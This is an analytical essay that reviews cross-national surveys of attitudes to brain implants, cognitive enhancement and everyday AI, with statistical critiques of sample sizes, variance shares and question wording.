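The four countries averaged about 157 participants each. If each person rated both kinds of data, a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations (2.8 / √157) of the difference between a person's two ratings. Finding the same preference in four such samples is good evidence that it is not peculiar to one country. But a difference between two countries in the size of the preference would need to be about 0.32 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/157)) to have the same chance of detection, so the experiments could easily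 miss a real but moderate national difference.

Americans who saw the brain as central to their identity were less willing to share brain data. *The reluctant allure of neurotechnologies across cultures* concludes that people treat such data as sensitive because they associate the brain with the self. This explanation has weaker support than the reluctance itself, because the link with identity appeared only in the American sample.

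A statistically significant correlation in only the American sample doesn't show that Americans differ from Europeans. If the true correlation between identity and reluctance were 0.15 in all four countries, samples of 157 people would each produce a significant result a little under half the time, and there would be a 28% chance of a significant result in exactly one country. Testing the difference between countries directly would be more informative than comparing one significant result with three non-significant ones.

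### Which abilities people would alter

People also distinguish between mental abilities. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (2018), Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues asked 894 Americans about an imaginary brain stimulation device that had no side effects but was in short supply. The device could change eight abilities that people in an earlier study had considered central to who they are, such as kindness, empathy and mood, and eight that were less central, such as memory, concentration and mathematical ability.

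One group decided whether to use the device on themselves, and another whether to use it on other people. The first group slightly preferred changing less central abilities, such as memory, to changing central ones, such as kindness (a difference of 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5). The second group had the opposite preference, by 0.18 points.

Participants also preferred repairing an injured brain to enhancing a healthy one much more strongly for other people (0.63 points) than for themselves (0.16). The paper prints the first figure as 6.317, which is impossible on a five-point scale, but the accompanying statistics show that the decimal point is misplaced.

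Medaglia and colleagues ran the two surveys separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also told respondents to use the whole scale, so the ratings are useful for ranking abilities but not for estimating demand. Still, the abilities people preferred to change in themselves, such as memory and concentration, are ones that advocates of merger promise to improve.

### How people see someone with an implant

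Acceptance also depends on how people would treat a neighbour or colleague who had merged with a machine. In *Understanding Perception of Human Augmentation*, Villa, Niess and colleagues (2023) asked 506 people in Colombia, Germany, Japan and the United States to imagine spending 15 minutes alone at a café table with a stranger. The researchers randomly varied whether the stranger had a brain implant, an artificial eye or artificial legs, and whether the stranger had previously had a disability or been healthy.

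This study measures the effects of random changes to a scenario and the differences between countries on the same scale, from 1 to 7, so the two can be compared. A positive number in the first two columns of figures means that people viewed a stranger less favourably if the stranger had been healthy, or had a brain implant.

| Judgement | Healthy instead of disabled | Brain implant instead of artificial legs | Largest gap between two countries |
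|---|---|---|---|
| The person is dangerous | +0.48 | +0.40 | 0.24 (Germany and Colombia) |
| The person's achievements count for less | +0.82 | +0.27 | 0.89 (Germany and Japan) |
| The person acted for personal benefit | +0.56 | −0.15 | 0.89 (Germany and Japan) |
| Negative feelings towards the person | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.48 (Japan and Colombia) |
| Access should be regulated | +0.43 | −0.17 | 0.47 (Japan and the United States) |

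People judged someone who had enhanced a healthy body more harshly on every measure in the table. They also thought a person with a brain implant was more dangerous than one with artificial legs, although some people in earlier interviews had worried about how hard an artificial leg could kick. They were more inclined to see a person as a robot, and not a normal human, with a brain implant than with an artificial eye (3.4 compared with 2.9).

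The gaps between countries are about as large as the effects of disability, but they are less reliable. Villa and colleagues recruited mainly through universities and personal contacts, and only 65 respondents were Japanese. The Colombians were 29 years old on average and the Americans 44, so age could explain part of any gap between them. Choosing the widest of six possible gaps also makes country look more important than a single planned comparison would.

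The paper reports identical national averages for privacy and for seeing the person as a robot, so one set must be a mistake. Its descriptions of the scale for wanting an augmentation also contradict each other, so it is unclear whether Germans were the most or the least willing.

### Effects beside the gaps between countries

The next table compares the main experimental effects with some of the widest gaps between countries in the polls. It shows each as a percentage of the full range of possible results.

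| Comparison | Size (%) |
|---|---|
| Treatment or enhancement: willingness to use a BCI, Germany | 52 |
| Worn or implanted: willingness to use a BCI, Germany | 9 |
| Order of questions: willingness to use a BCI, Germany | 5 |
| Restoring or enhancing: adoption, United States | 5.5 |
| Resistance to infection or younger-looking skin: adoption, United States | 10 |
| Brazil and France: support for technology to raise intelligence | 40 |
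| Spain and Britain: acceptability of augmentation | 35 |
| India and the United States: would consider a brain chip | 27 |

The comparison is rough because the measures differ. The German figures are changes in an average rating, which could come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot. The other figures are differences in the percentage of people who gave a particular answer. The national gaps are also between countries near the top and bottom of rankings of 11 to 17 places, and most pairs of countries are much closer together.

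With those cautions, question order and whether a device is worn or implanted seem to have too little effect to produce the widest national gaps. The device's purpose could have a large enough effect, and YouGov's question about a brain chip did not state one. If 60% of Indians and 20% of Americans had pictured a medical treatment, an effect as large as the German one would create a gap of about 21 points (0.4 × 52), even if people in the two countries felt the same about each use. That would be most of the 27-point gap YouGov found. Nobody has reported what respondents pictured, so this is only a possibility.

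Researchers have not yet run the same vignette experiment in many parts of the world, with careful translation and comparable samples. Sattler and Pietralla call for international samples to find out whether views differ systematically and why. The study would have to include countries such as India, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia, because the existing experiments come almost entirely from Europe and the United States.

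The experiment would also need far more people than the cross-national experiments so far. If the enhancement label lowers adoption by 10 percentage points more in one country than in another, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 1,600 people per country, roughly ten times the average in the brain-data experiments. This is because the standard error of the difference is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each country, and it must be about 3.6 points.

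## Attitudes to everyday AI across countries

Someone who lets a chatbot handle much of their remembering and deciding has already taken the mildest step towards cognitive merger, even without an implant. Surveys from 2026 show that people in most countries are, on balance, more positive than negative about AI, and that people in Asia are generally keener than those in Europe and North America. Acceptance of brain chips follows a loosely similar regional pattern. Brazilians, for example, are as worried about AI as Americans, but they were far keener on technology that raises intelligence.

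### Three surveys from 2026

The polling company Gallup, working with Microsoft, published results from 37 countries in September and plans to cover about 140. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81% of people across these countries had heard of AI tools and a median of 43% used them daily. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Majorities expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

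Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in Western countries. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top. It is too early to conclude that such worry is uniquely Western, as Diego-Rosell told Gault it seems to be, because Gallup had no results yet for Germany or France, and two of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed are in the Middle East and North Africa. Diego-Rosell suggests that when people are under a lot of stress, it may affect how they feel about AI.

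Pew's survey also covered 37 countries, though not the same 37 as Gallup's. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. A median of 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years, while 9% expected more jobs and 25% were unsure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia (76% each), followed by the United States (71%). Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job gains than losses (27% against 26%).

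Pew also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. According to APN's Russian summary of the survey, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), the share of people who were mainly concerned was highest in Australia (53%), followed by the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%).

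The two summaries differ on which countries lean towards excitement. TechSpot names only Israel, while APN also names Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Pew's 2025 results partly support the longer list, because South Korea and Nigeria were already among the most optimistic countries then. South Koreans therefore seem to expect heavy job losses without being mainly worried about AI.

The research company Ipsos has tracked opinion on AI in 32 countries for five years. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that nearly equal shares of people are excited and nervous about AI, and they are often the same people. On average, Asians and Latin Americans are more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous. The survey found that 54% of respondents thought AI products had already changed their lives,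 and 66% expected a greater impact over the next three to five years.

Ipsos reports little change in attitudes since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. But the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Why one survey looks hopeful and another gloomy

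Gallup mainly found optimism and Pew mainly found pessimism, but the findings are compatible. A translator who enjoys using a chatbot but expects it to take her job could report positive feelings to Gallup, predict job losses to Pew, and tell Ipsos that she is both excited and nervous. On Pew's question about daily life, she would probably choose "equally concerned and excited", the most common answer in many countries.

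Pew's middle option makes a big difference to the results. If a survey offered only good and bad feelings, the 41% in the middle would have to choose one. If about two-thirds of them leaned towards excitement, a country where concern outweighed excitement on Pew's question could easily come out as positive on a question like Gallup's.

The three companies also reach people differently. Gallup's World Poll normally draws random samples and interviews people by phone or in person, while Ipsos normally uses online panels. In poorer countries, these panels skew urban and educated, which may explain some of the enthusiasm Ipsos finds in Asia and Latin America. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy to understand in one country could also confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much.

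Despite these differences, all three companies find that hope and worry coexist and that there is more worry in wealthy Western countries than elsewhere. This regional pattern is unlikely to come from any one questionnaire or sampling method.

### More use does not always mean less worry

Gallup found that people who use AI more often generally trust it more and feel better about it. Countries with more users also tended to be more positive, but several wealthy Western countries with many daily users were exceptions.

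AI users can be less worried than non-users in every country even when a country with more users is more worried overall. Suppose 60% of people in one country use AI daily, and 50% of users and 70% of non-users there are worried. Overall, 58% are worried (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70). In a second country, 30% use AI daily, and 20% of users and 40% of non-users are worried, which makes 34% overall. Worry is 20 points lower among users in both countries, so something other than use must explain why the country with twice the share of users is more worried.

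Growing use of AI is therefore not enough reason to predict that Americans will warm to it, or to closer forms of merger. Gallup's data don't show whether using AI builds trust or whether trusting people use it more. Its trust question also asked only whether AI provides accurate information, and a person could trust a chatbot's facts but still not want its help in deciding whom to marry.

### Agents that act for people, or as them

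The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public views on AI, has asked questions closer to merger. Its Global Dialogues surveys each cover about 1,000 people. The sixth, in August 2025, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes how the line between an agent acting for a person and acting as that person is blurring. An agent that negotiates in someone's name, using their style and private information, partly stands in for their judgement.

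About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters, such as money and medical decisions, even if asking makes the agents slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial errors were very important.

The preference for being asked before an AI acts is awkward for advocates of merger. An agent that books flights can easily check first, but a system merged with someone's thinking could not, because it would have to contribute continuously, faster than the person could approve each step. People who want to approve an AI system's decisions may accept a capable assistant but refuse a closer bond, however well it works.

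In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. Family doctors and public research institutions were the only groups they trusted more than their chatbots. Distrust of faith and community leaders was 13 points higher than distrust of chatbots. The question was whether each would act in the respondent's best interests, which is more relevant to merger than Gallup's question about accuracy. But an implant's manufacturer controls its software and may hold its data, so trust in the chatbot alone would not be enough.

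The project also reports that the global public consistently thinks AI could make better decisions on its behalf than elected representatives. In the sixth round, however, 38% agreed, which is a large minority.

Neither article explains how the project recruits participants, and those in the sixth round seem to have been unusually young and urban. The project reports that a majority of participants use AI daily, including 53% of those aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older adults. If these figures all describe the same measure, at least 73% of participants must have been 35 or under for the total to pass 50% (0.73 × 53 + 0.27 × 42 = 50). By the same reasoning, at least 80% must have lived in cities, where 53% used AI daily, compared with 38% in rural areas. Both shares are far higher than among the world's adults.

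The regional results are even less reliable. If the 1,032 participants had been split evenly among Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, each region would have had about 206 people and a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even with random sampling. The demand for permission is large enough that these problems don't change the overall finding, at least for the kind of people who took part.

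### Does liking AI go with accepting a brain chip?

If people saw a brain chip as a more powerful chatbot, countries that are optimistic about AI should also be the most willing to have brain chips. A proper test would compare the full national results from YouGov's brain-chip poll and the Ipsos survey. The Ipsos summary compares regions, so the closest national figures are Pew's, which news reports give mainly for countries at the top of each list. The table also shows support for technology to make people more intelligent, from the SIENNA telephone survey. Figures are percentages, and a dash means that the survey left the country out or the news reports give no figure for it.

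| Country | Would not consider a brain chip (2024) | Support intelligence technology (2019) | Expect AI to reduce jobs (2026) | More concerned than excited about AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 47 | 71 | 52 |
| Britain | 79 | – | 61 | – |
| Canada | 75 | – | 61 | 50 |
| Brazil | – | 75 | – | 52 |
| Greece | – | 61 | 68 | – |
| South Korea | – | 59 | 76 | – |
| France | – | 35 | 60 | – |

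Only three countries have figures for both brain chips and jobs. The rank correlation between the two is 0, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), because Americans are the most pessimistic about jobs, Britons are the firmest in refusing a chip, and Britain and Canada tie on jobs. But with three countries, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. All three are also among the more reluctant countries in YouGov's poll, so comparing them can't help explain differences such as the one between Canada and India.

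Four countries have figures for both jobs and intelligence technology. With d as the difference between a country's two ranks, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), or 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4. The countries that expect more job losses were, if anything, keener on raising intelligence, whereas one would expect them to be less keen if gloom about AI and dislike of enhancement went together. This is very weak evidence, because a correlation at least this high would occur by chance in 9 of the 24 possible orderings.

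The share of people who are mainly concerned about AI is the same in Brazil as in the United States, yet support for intelligence technology was 28 points higher in Brazil. The surveys were seven years apart and Brazilians may have changed their minds, but a gap that large is hard to explain if a single attitude to technology determines both answers. Similarly, Pew Research Center found in 2025 that roughly half of adults in both Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, but Italians were nearly twice as willing as Americans to consider a brain chip (20% against 11%).

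In other countries, optimism about AI does go with willingness to get a brain chip. India was among the most optimistic countries about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, and Indonesia stands out for its optimism in survey results charted by Stanford HAI. Both were among the three markets where people were most willing to get brain chips. However, YouGov's samples there consist of urban, online people, who are probably keener on both technologies than their compatriots.

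Between 2021 and 2024, EU citizens in Eurobarometer's surveys became slightly more hopeful about brain enhancement but less hopeful about AI, which also suggests that the two attitudes are separate. A country's optimism about AI may be a modest clue to its willingness to have brain chips, but it can't replace survey questions about brain chips themselves.

### Income, age, religion and trust

Income is the most promising explanation for the differences in attitudes to AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic. A separate poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June found the same, and people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society. People in advanced economies, where more people do office work that AI can do, were especially concerned about white-collar and entry-level jobs.

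But income does not explain everything, since South Korea and Israel are wealthy and relatively optimistic. Some of the apparent calm in poorer countries may also be uncertainty, which could turn into worry as people learn more. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people are more often unsure.

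People with higher incomes seem to benefit more from AI, even though people in richer countries are more worried about it. In the Ipsos survey, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 54% of low-income workers.

Age probably explains less. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found that older adults were more likely to be mainly concerned. If people over 50 were 20 points more likely to be concerned than younger adults, and made up half of adults in one country and a quarter in another, age would produce a gap of only 5 points between the countries (20 × 0.25). By APN's figures, the gap between the United States and South Korea is more than 30 points, and South Korea has the older population. The age pattern is also weakening because concern has recently grown among young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

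A country's religiosity does not predict its attitude to AI well either. Nigeria, Ghana, Egypt and Palestine are all devout, but people in the first two are fairly hopeful about AI and people in the last two are negative. Religious Americans are the most opposed to brain chips, but that seems to reflect beliefs about altering the body, which using a chatbot does not involve.

Trust in institutions is harder to judge. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. But this trust can depend on who is in power. In the United States, 54% of people who were or leaned Republican trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of those who were or leaned Democratic. In the Global Dialogues, Asian participants trusted AI companies more than government, while Europeans trusted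 public institutions more. Enthusiasm for AI in Asia is therefore unlikely to rest mainly on trust in government, unless the project's participants were unusual in this respect too.

These explanations also overlap. Poorer countries tend to have younger and more religious populations, and the effects are hard to separate with only 37 countries. Data on individuals would help, especially if the same people answered questions about both AI and brain chips.

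### Using an assistant is not consent to merger

That people like chatbots does not mean they would accept a brain implant. They can close a chatbot at any time, switch to a competitor or keep it away from private matters. Removing an implant requires another operation, and its user depends on one company for repairs and updates. Even with chatbots, use is weak evidence of approval, because many people use AI at work whether they like it or not. Americans are the clearest example, as they use AI a great deal but feel more negative than positive about it.

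A person who has let an assistant plan, write and remember for ten years could also find it hard to work without one, even though they never decided to depend on it. Gallup's measure of daily use would count that person the same as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening. To learn about the mildest form of merger, pollsters would have to ask which kinds of thinking people hand over to AI, which they insist on doing themselves, and how they would feel if they lost the assistant.

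## How deep the national differences go

National differences in attitudes to merging with machines are real but small compared with the disagreements within each country. In the polls that published enough figures to calculate it, a respondent's country accounts for about 4% to 13% of the variation in answers. Countries rank in a fairly similar order when pollsters change a general question about enhancement. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order stays the same after people learn about the subject and discuss it, or shown that it comes from different moral values.

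### How much of the variation lies between countries

The between-country share of variance is the fraction of the total variation in individual answers that is associated with the country people live in. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and a share p of all respondents said yes, the variance of individual answers is p(1 − p). The between-country share is the variance of the national yes shares around p, divided by p(1 − p). It would be 0% if every country had the same percentage of yes answers, and 100% if everyone within a country gave the same answer but countries differed.

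In Kaspersky's figures for 16 countries, differences between countries account for about 3.6% of the variation in whether people find augmentation acceptable. The share who find it acceptable averages 42.8%, counting each country equally. The variance between countries is 0.0087, and the total variance is 0.428 × 0.572, or about 0.245. The other 96% of the variation is disagreement among people in the same country. Two random respondents from the same country would give different answers about 47% of the time, and two from different countries about 49% of the time.

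YouGov (2024) published too few national figures on brain chips to calculate exactly how much of the variance in answers lies between markets, but enough to calculate an upper limit. National figures ranged from 11% to 38%, with an average of 20%. The variance between markets, V, would be largest if every market were at one of these extremes, which gives (0.38 − 0.20)(0.20 − 0.11) = 0.0162. Dividing by the total variance, 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, gives an upper limit of about 10%. The true share must be lower because some markets are in the middle. YouGov gave exact figures for seven of the 17 markets, and the other ten must average about 17% to bring the overall figure to 20%. Depending on how much those ten differ, between 4% and 7% of the variance lies between markets.

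The table adds three questions from the SIENNA telephone survey.

| Question | Countries or markets | Widest gap (points) | Between-country share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation is acceptable (Kaspersky) | 16 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Would consider a brain chip (YouGov) | 17 | 27 | 4 to 7 |
| Support technology to make people more intelligent (SIENNA) | 11 | 40 | 7 |
| Some employers may require enhancement (SIENNA) | 11 | 51 | 12 |
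| Parents may enhance a healthy baby (SIENNA) | 11 | 57 | 13 |

These shares depend on which countries took part. Leaving out South Africa alone would cut the figure for babies from 13% to 8.5%, and adding Nigeria or Pakistan could change any of the shares.

Gender explains even less of the variation than country does. Among men, 25% were willing to consider a brain chip, compared with 15% of women. With equal numbers of each, gender accounts for 0.05² / 0.16, or about 1.6% of the variation. In Kaspersky's poll it accounts for about 1%. Country and gender together would still predict a person's answer poorly.

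Cultural evolution researchers use essentially the same ratio, called F_ST, to measure how far two populations differ. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites values of 0.10 to 0.20 from comparisons of the United States and China with other countries across the attitudes and beliefs in the World Values Survey. On the intelligence technology question, values for the United States compared with each of the other ten SIENNA countries range from almost 0 (Sweden) to 0.08 (Brazil). Americans therefore seem to differ from other nations less on this question than on attitudes in general, although the two sets of countries are not the same and the SIENNA values come from only one question.

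Even on basic values, countries have much in common. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three large data sets, two of them covering more than 60 countries each, and found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. Only conformity showed a pattern suggesting that people within a culture share a view of its importance.

### Why a small share can still change a law

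Squaring makes national gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose 60% of people in one country say yes and 40% in another. The overall figure is 50%, the variance between countries (V) is 0.1² = 0.01, and the between-country share of the total variance is 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%. Kaspersky's poll shows about the same share, but in this example it occurs even though majorities in the two countries give opposite answers.

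In the actual polls, the majority view differs between countries. More than half of respondents found augmentation acceptable in Portugal, Spain and Morocco, exactly half did in Italy, and fewer than half did in the other 12 countries. Majorities favoured intelligence technology in six countries and opposed it in the Netherlands, Germany and France, while Swedes and Americans were about evenly split. Because each country makes its own laws, Brazil and France could adopt opposite rules even though both have many supporters and opponents.

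By contrast, no market YouGov covered had a majority who said they would consider a brain chip, so the markets differ only in the size of the minority who did. That difference could matter a great deal to a company deciding where to sell implants, but no parliament could point to a majority of willing users.

### What could create or enlarge the gaps

#### Habits of answering

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes, is more common among older and less educated people, and it also varies by country. *Clusters of cultures*, an article on how Europeans answer questions about family and gender, cites a finding that people in Spain, Italy and Greece agree more readily than people in Germany, France and England. Kaspersky's survey shows a similar pattern, with an average of 53% finding augmentation acceptable in the three Mediterranean countries, compared with 32% in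 Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Acquiescence may therefore explain some of that difference.

A difference in this habit alone could flip a majority. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries truly favour a technology, but 5% in the first country and 25% in the second agree with every statement. A poll would show 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 43% in favour in the first country and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55% in the second. Asking the opposite question as well, as the Sentience Institute did about slowing AI, would reveal the habit, because agreement with the two statements would total 105% in the first country and 125% in the second. SIENNA's three agree-or-disagree statements all favoured wider use of enhancement, so their results can't be corrected this way.

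Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, probably explains some of SIENNA's results. Country accounts for more of the variation in answers to the table's two agree-or-disagree statements than in answers to the question about intelligence technology, which offered support and opposition equally. Acquiescence would also help explain why graduates agreed less often than others with the statements about babies and employers, even though they were keener on enhancement overall.

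But a general tendency to say yes can't explain most of the Mediterranean enthusiasm. Greeks were the least likely of Kaspersky's 16 nationalities to want government regulation, and three-quarters of Spaniards refused a brain chip. In the SIENNA survey, support for intelligence technology averaged 26 points higher in Spain and Greece than in France and Germany. The gap was smaller, about 17 points, on the agree-or-disagree statement about babies, where a tendency to say yes should have made it larger.

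Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle, which can also distort results. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, an article about surveys of diverse populations, warns that researchers can mistake such response styles for real differences between groups. A national preference for the middle would reduce both approval and opposition, which may partly explain why so few Spaniards opposed augmentation outright. But Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles as an explanation for their results on values, so these styles don't distort every international comparison.

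#### Whether the question means the same thing everywhere

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same attitude in the same way in each country. Survey researchers often write a person's answer x as

x = τ + λη + ε

where η is the attitude they want to measure, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the answer that someone with a neutral attitude would give, and ε is everything else. If translators render "acceptable" with a word closer to "tolerable" in one language and closer to "good" in another, τ will be higher in the first. The two countries will then have different averages even if their attitudes are identical.

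Researchers test for invariance in stages. They first check whether the same questions group together in every country. They then check whether the loadings (λ) are equal across countries, which makes it fair to compare how attitudes relate to one another. Finally, they check whether the intercepts (τ) are equal too, which is necessary for comparing national averages. The test needs several questions about the same attitude. Kaspersky, YouGov and SIENNA's pollsters each based their headline ranking on a single question, so nobody can test those rankings this way.

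In early 2016, Bard and colleagues surveyed 11,716 adults in ten European countries and the United States about neuroenhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve a healthy mind. They took care over translation and used two scales of seven statements each, enough to test whether the statements in each scale are equally consistent in every country. Their article reports no such test, but it does report that the statements are reasonably consistent across all the countries combined, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.73.

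The same weakness affects polling on AI more widely. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions. They conclude that researchers don't use validated measures enough and that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

#### City samples and instant opinions

Urban and online samples probably enlarge the gaps between countries in the brain-chip poll. A rough correction for missing rural people suggests that the figure for all of India is about 25% instead of 38%. That would lower the between-country share from 4–7% to 3–6%, and a similar correction for Indonesia would lower it further.

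Only a minority of those who came to Bard and colleagues' public events had heard of neuroenhancement, and many poll respondents must also be hearing of it for the first time and forming an opinion on the spot. Random guesses make national differences look smaller. If half the respondents in every country answered by tossing a coin, a true gap of 40 points between two countries would appear as 20. Guessing creates differences only when people in one country guess under a common influence, such as a week of alarming headlines about Neuralink.

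### Three tests of depth

A gap between countries could be shallow even if it isn't an accident of sampling or translation. Britons might be wary of implants only because they have read more about hacking, in which case a secure device would win them over. Three tests can help tell deep differences from shallow ones. A deep difference should persist when the questions are reworded, and it should persist after people learn more about the subject and discuss it. It should also follow people's moral values more closely than their trust in companies and governments, their estimates of the risk or their expectations about who will get access.

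#### Changes of wording

Only five countries took part in both the Kaspersky poll, which asked about augmenting the body, and the SIENNA poll, which asked about making people more intelligent. From most to least favourable, Kaspersky's order was Spain, Greece, Germany, the Netherlands and France. SIENNA's was the same except that Germany and the Netherlands swapped places, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Agreement at least this close occurs in 5 of the 120 possible orderings, so it would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the rankings reflect something consistent about the countries, although part of it could be national habits in answering surveys.

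The size of the gaps is much less stable. When people were asked about a brain chip, Britons were still more likely to refuse than Germans, and Germans more likely than Spaniards, but only 4 points separated the three countries. Question wording can also shift one country's result by as much as the gap between two countries. Pew Research Center and YouGov figures for Americans' interest in a brain chip differ by 9 points, the same as the gap between Italy and the United States in YouGov's poll.

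The order of countries therefore passes this test for general questions about enhancement, but the size of the gaps does not. It is fairly safe to say that southern Europeans are more open to enhancement than the French, but not that they are twice as open.

#### Information and discussion

The best way to test how deep these differences go would be to survey random samples of people in several countries, give them balanced information, let them discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. If the gaps came from unfamiliarity or a misunderstood phrase, they should shrink. They could also grow if people think the question through and find that their values differ.

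Bard and colleagues came closer to this than most. Before their survey, the project behind it held more than 60 public events in ten European countries, including focus groups of eight people, debates, science cafés, a hackathon and exhibitions with 500 or more visitors. Scientists, teachers, students, military officers and members of the public took part. But the events were meant to find out which arguments people raise, and the researchers turned the 14 most common ones into survey statements. They report no measure of opinion before and after the discussions, so we can't tell whether the countries moved closer together.

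The details of the stories used in the survey had little effect on people's willingness to try enhancement. Each respondent read one story about a worker who either wants a promotion or fears losing their job, and another about a student facing exams. Both characters decide to try a pill or a device that sends a weak current through pads on the head. The researchers randomly varied the character's gender and past performance, the method, and whether it improved abilities by 10% or 50%. Raising the benefit from 10% to 50% increased people's willingness to do the same by only about 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. Together, the four details explained about 0.5% of the variation in willingness.

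But short descriptions are a weak substitute for a day of discussion, and a small effect on individuals doesn't show what happens to the gaps between countries. No one appears to have run this test.

#### Moral values, or trust, risk and access

Individual attitudes to enhancement follow something like moral values. Bard and colleagues found that the 14 statements formed two groups. The group they call "societal and protective" includes the views that people should be content with their talents, that achievements should come from effort, and that enhancement will threaten social cohesion. The group they call "individual and proactionary" includes the views that trying to overcome our limits is part of human nature and that safe enhancers should be sold as consumer products.

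Many respondents agreed with arguments both for and against enhancement. About 68% agreed that it is human nature to try to overcome our limits, but 69% thought achievements should come from people's own effort rather than from pills and devices. Three-quarters opposed any use on children. Bard and colleagues suggest that the 15% who scored high on both scales may be truly ambivalent, though some may simply have agreed with everything.

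The two scales predicted willingness far better than anything else in the study. Age, gender, education and the details of the story together explained less than 2% of the variation. Adding the scales raised this to 28% for the work story and 27% for the exam story. Someone who scored 2 points higher on the individual scale was about 1.5 points more willing, five times the effect of the larger benefit. The researchers also analysed the exam story country by country and found no other consistent effects and no remarkable differences between countries.

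This is strong evidence that attitudes are organised in much the same way across these countries, but weaker evidence about values than it seems. Several of the statements express expectations rather than values. Someone can predict that enhancement will increase competition without thinking that good or bad, and a fear for social cohesion is an estimate of risk. Other statements nearly repeat the outcome, since a person who thinks enhancers should be available to all is unlikely to find the student's choice shocking.

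Nor does a strong link among individuals show that values cause the gaps between countries. By the estimates for the exam story, the gap in average willingness between two countries would be

gap = 0.76 × (difference on the individual scale) − 0.45 × (difference on the protective scale) + remainder

If two countries had the same averages on both scales, values would explain none of the gap between them, even if they predicted individual people's answers well. The article doesn't give the national averages needed for this equation.

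Other studies give conflicting hints about whether these differences reflect values or perceived risk. In the comparison of Canada, Germany and Spain, worries about practical consequences such as hacking differed slightly by country, while worries about the self did not, which suggests that risk matters more. SIENNA's question about reversibility suggests the opposite. If every opponent who would accept a reversible technology changed sides, support would rise from 75% to about 80% in Brazil and from 35% to about 45% in France. The gap would narrow only from 40 points to about 35, so fear of a permanent mistake explains little of it. Other practical concerns could still contribute, since opponents might distrust the companies involved or expect the technology to serve only the rich.

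Different ideas of the self could plausibly cause deep disagreement. Cultural psychologists have long argued that North Americans tend to define themselves by their own traits and East Asians more by their relationships. If so, an implant that changes someone's personality might seem a greater threat to identity in Chicago than in Osaka, while one that strains family ties might seem a greater threat in Osaka. But the research on brain data that linked reluctance to identity covered only Western countries, and the Japanese survey in which most people cared about remaining the same person had no Western comparison group. No study seems to have measured people's ideas of the self along with their willingness to merge with a machine in both North America and East Asia.

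On this test, then, values pass as an explanation of why individuals disagree and remain unproven as an explanation of why countries do.

### Is reluctance a bias towards things as they are?

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) argues that a good part of the opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. If people would drop their opposition once they noticed this mistake, even a moral objection may be shallower than it looks. The paper cites a study of Californian electricity customers who could choose between more reliable and cheaper supplies. Of those used to a reliable supply, 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the less reliable service. Of those used to the less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the reliable one.

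Bostrom and Ord test for bias by asking people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would have good ones. Most will say no, so they must believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few levels are optimal in this way, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were. Unless opponents can explain why it is, they have reason to suspect that they are biased.

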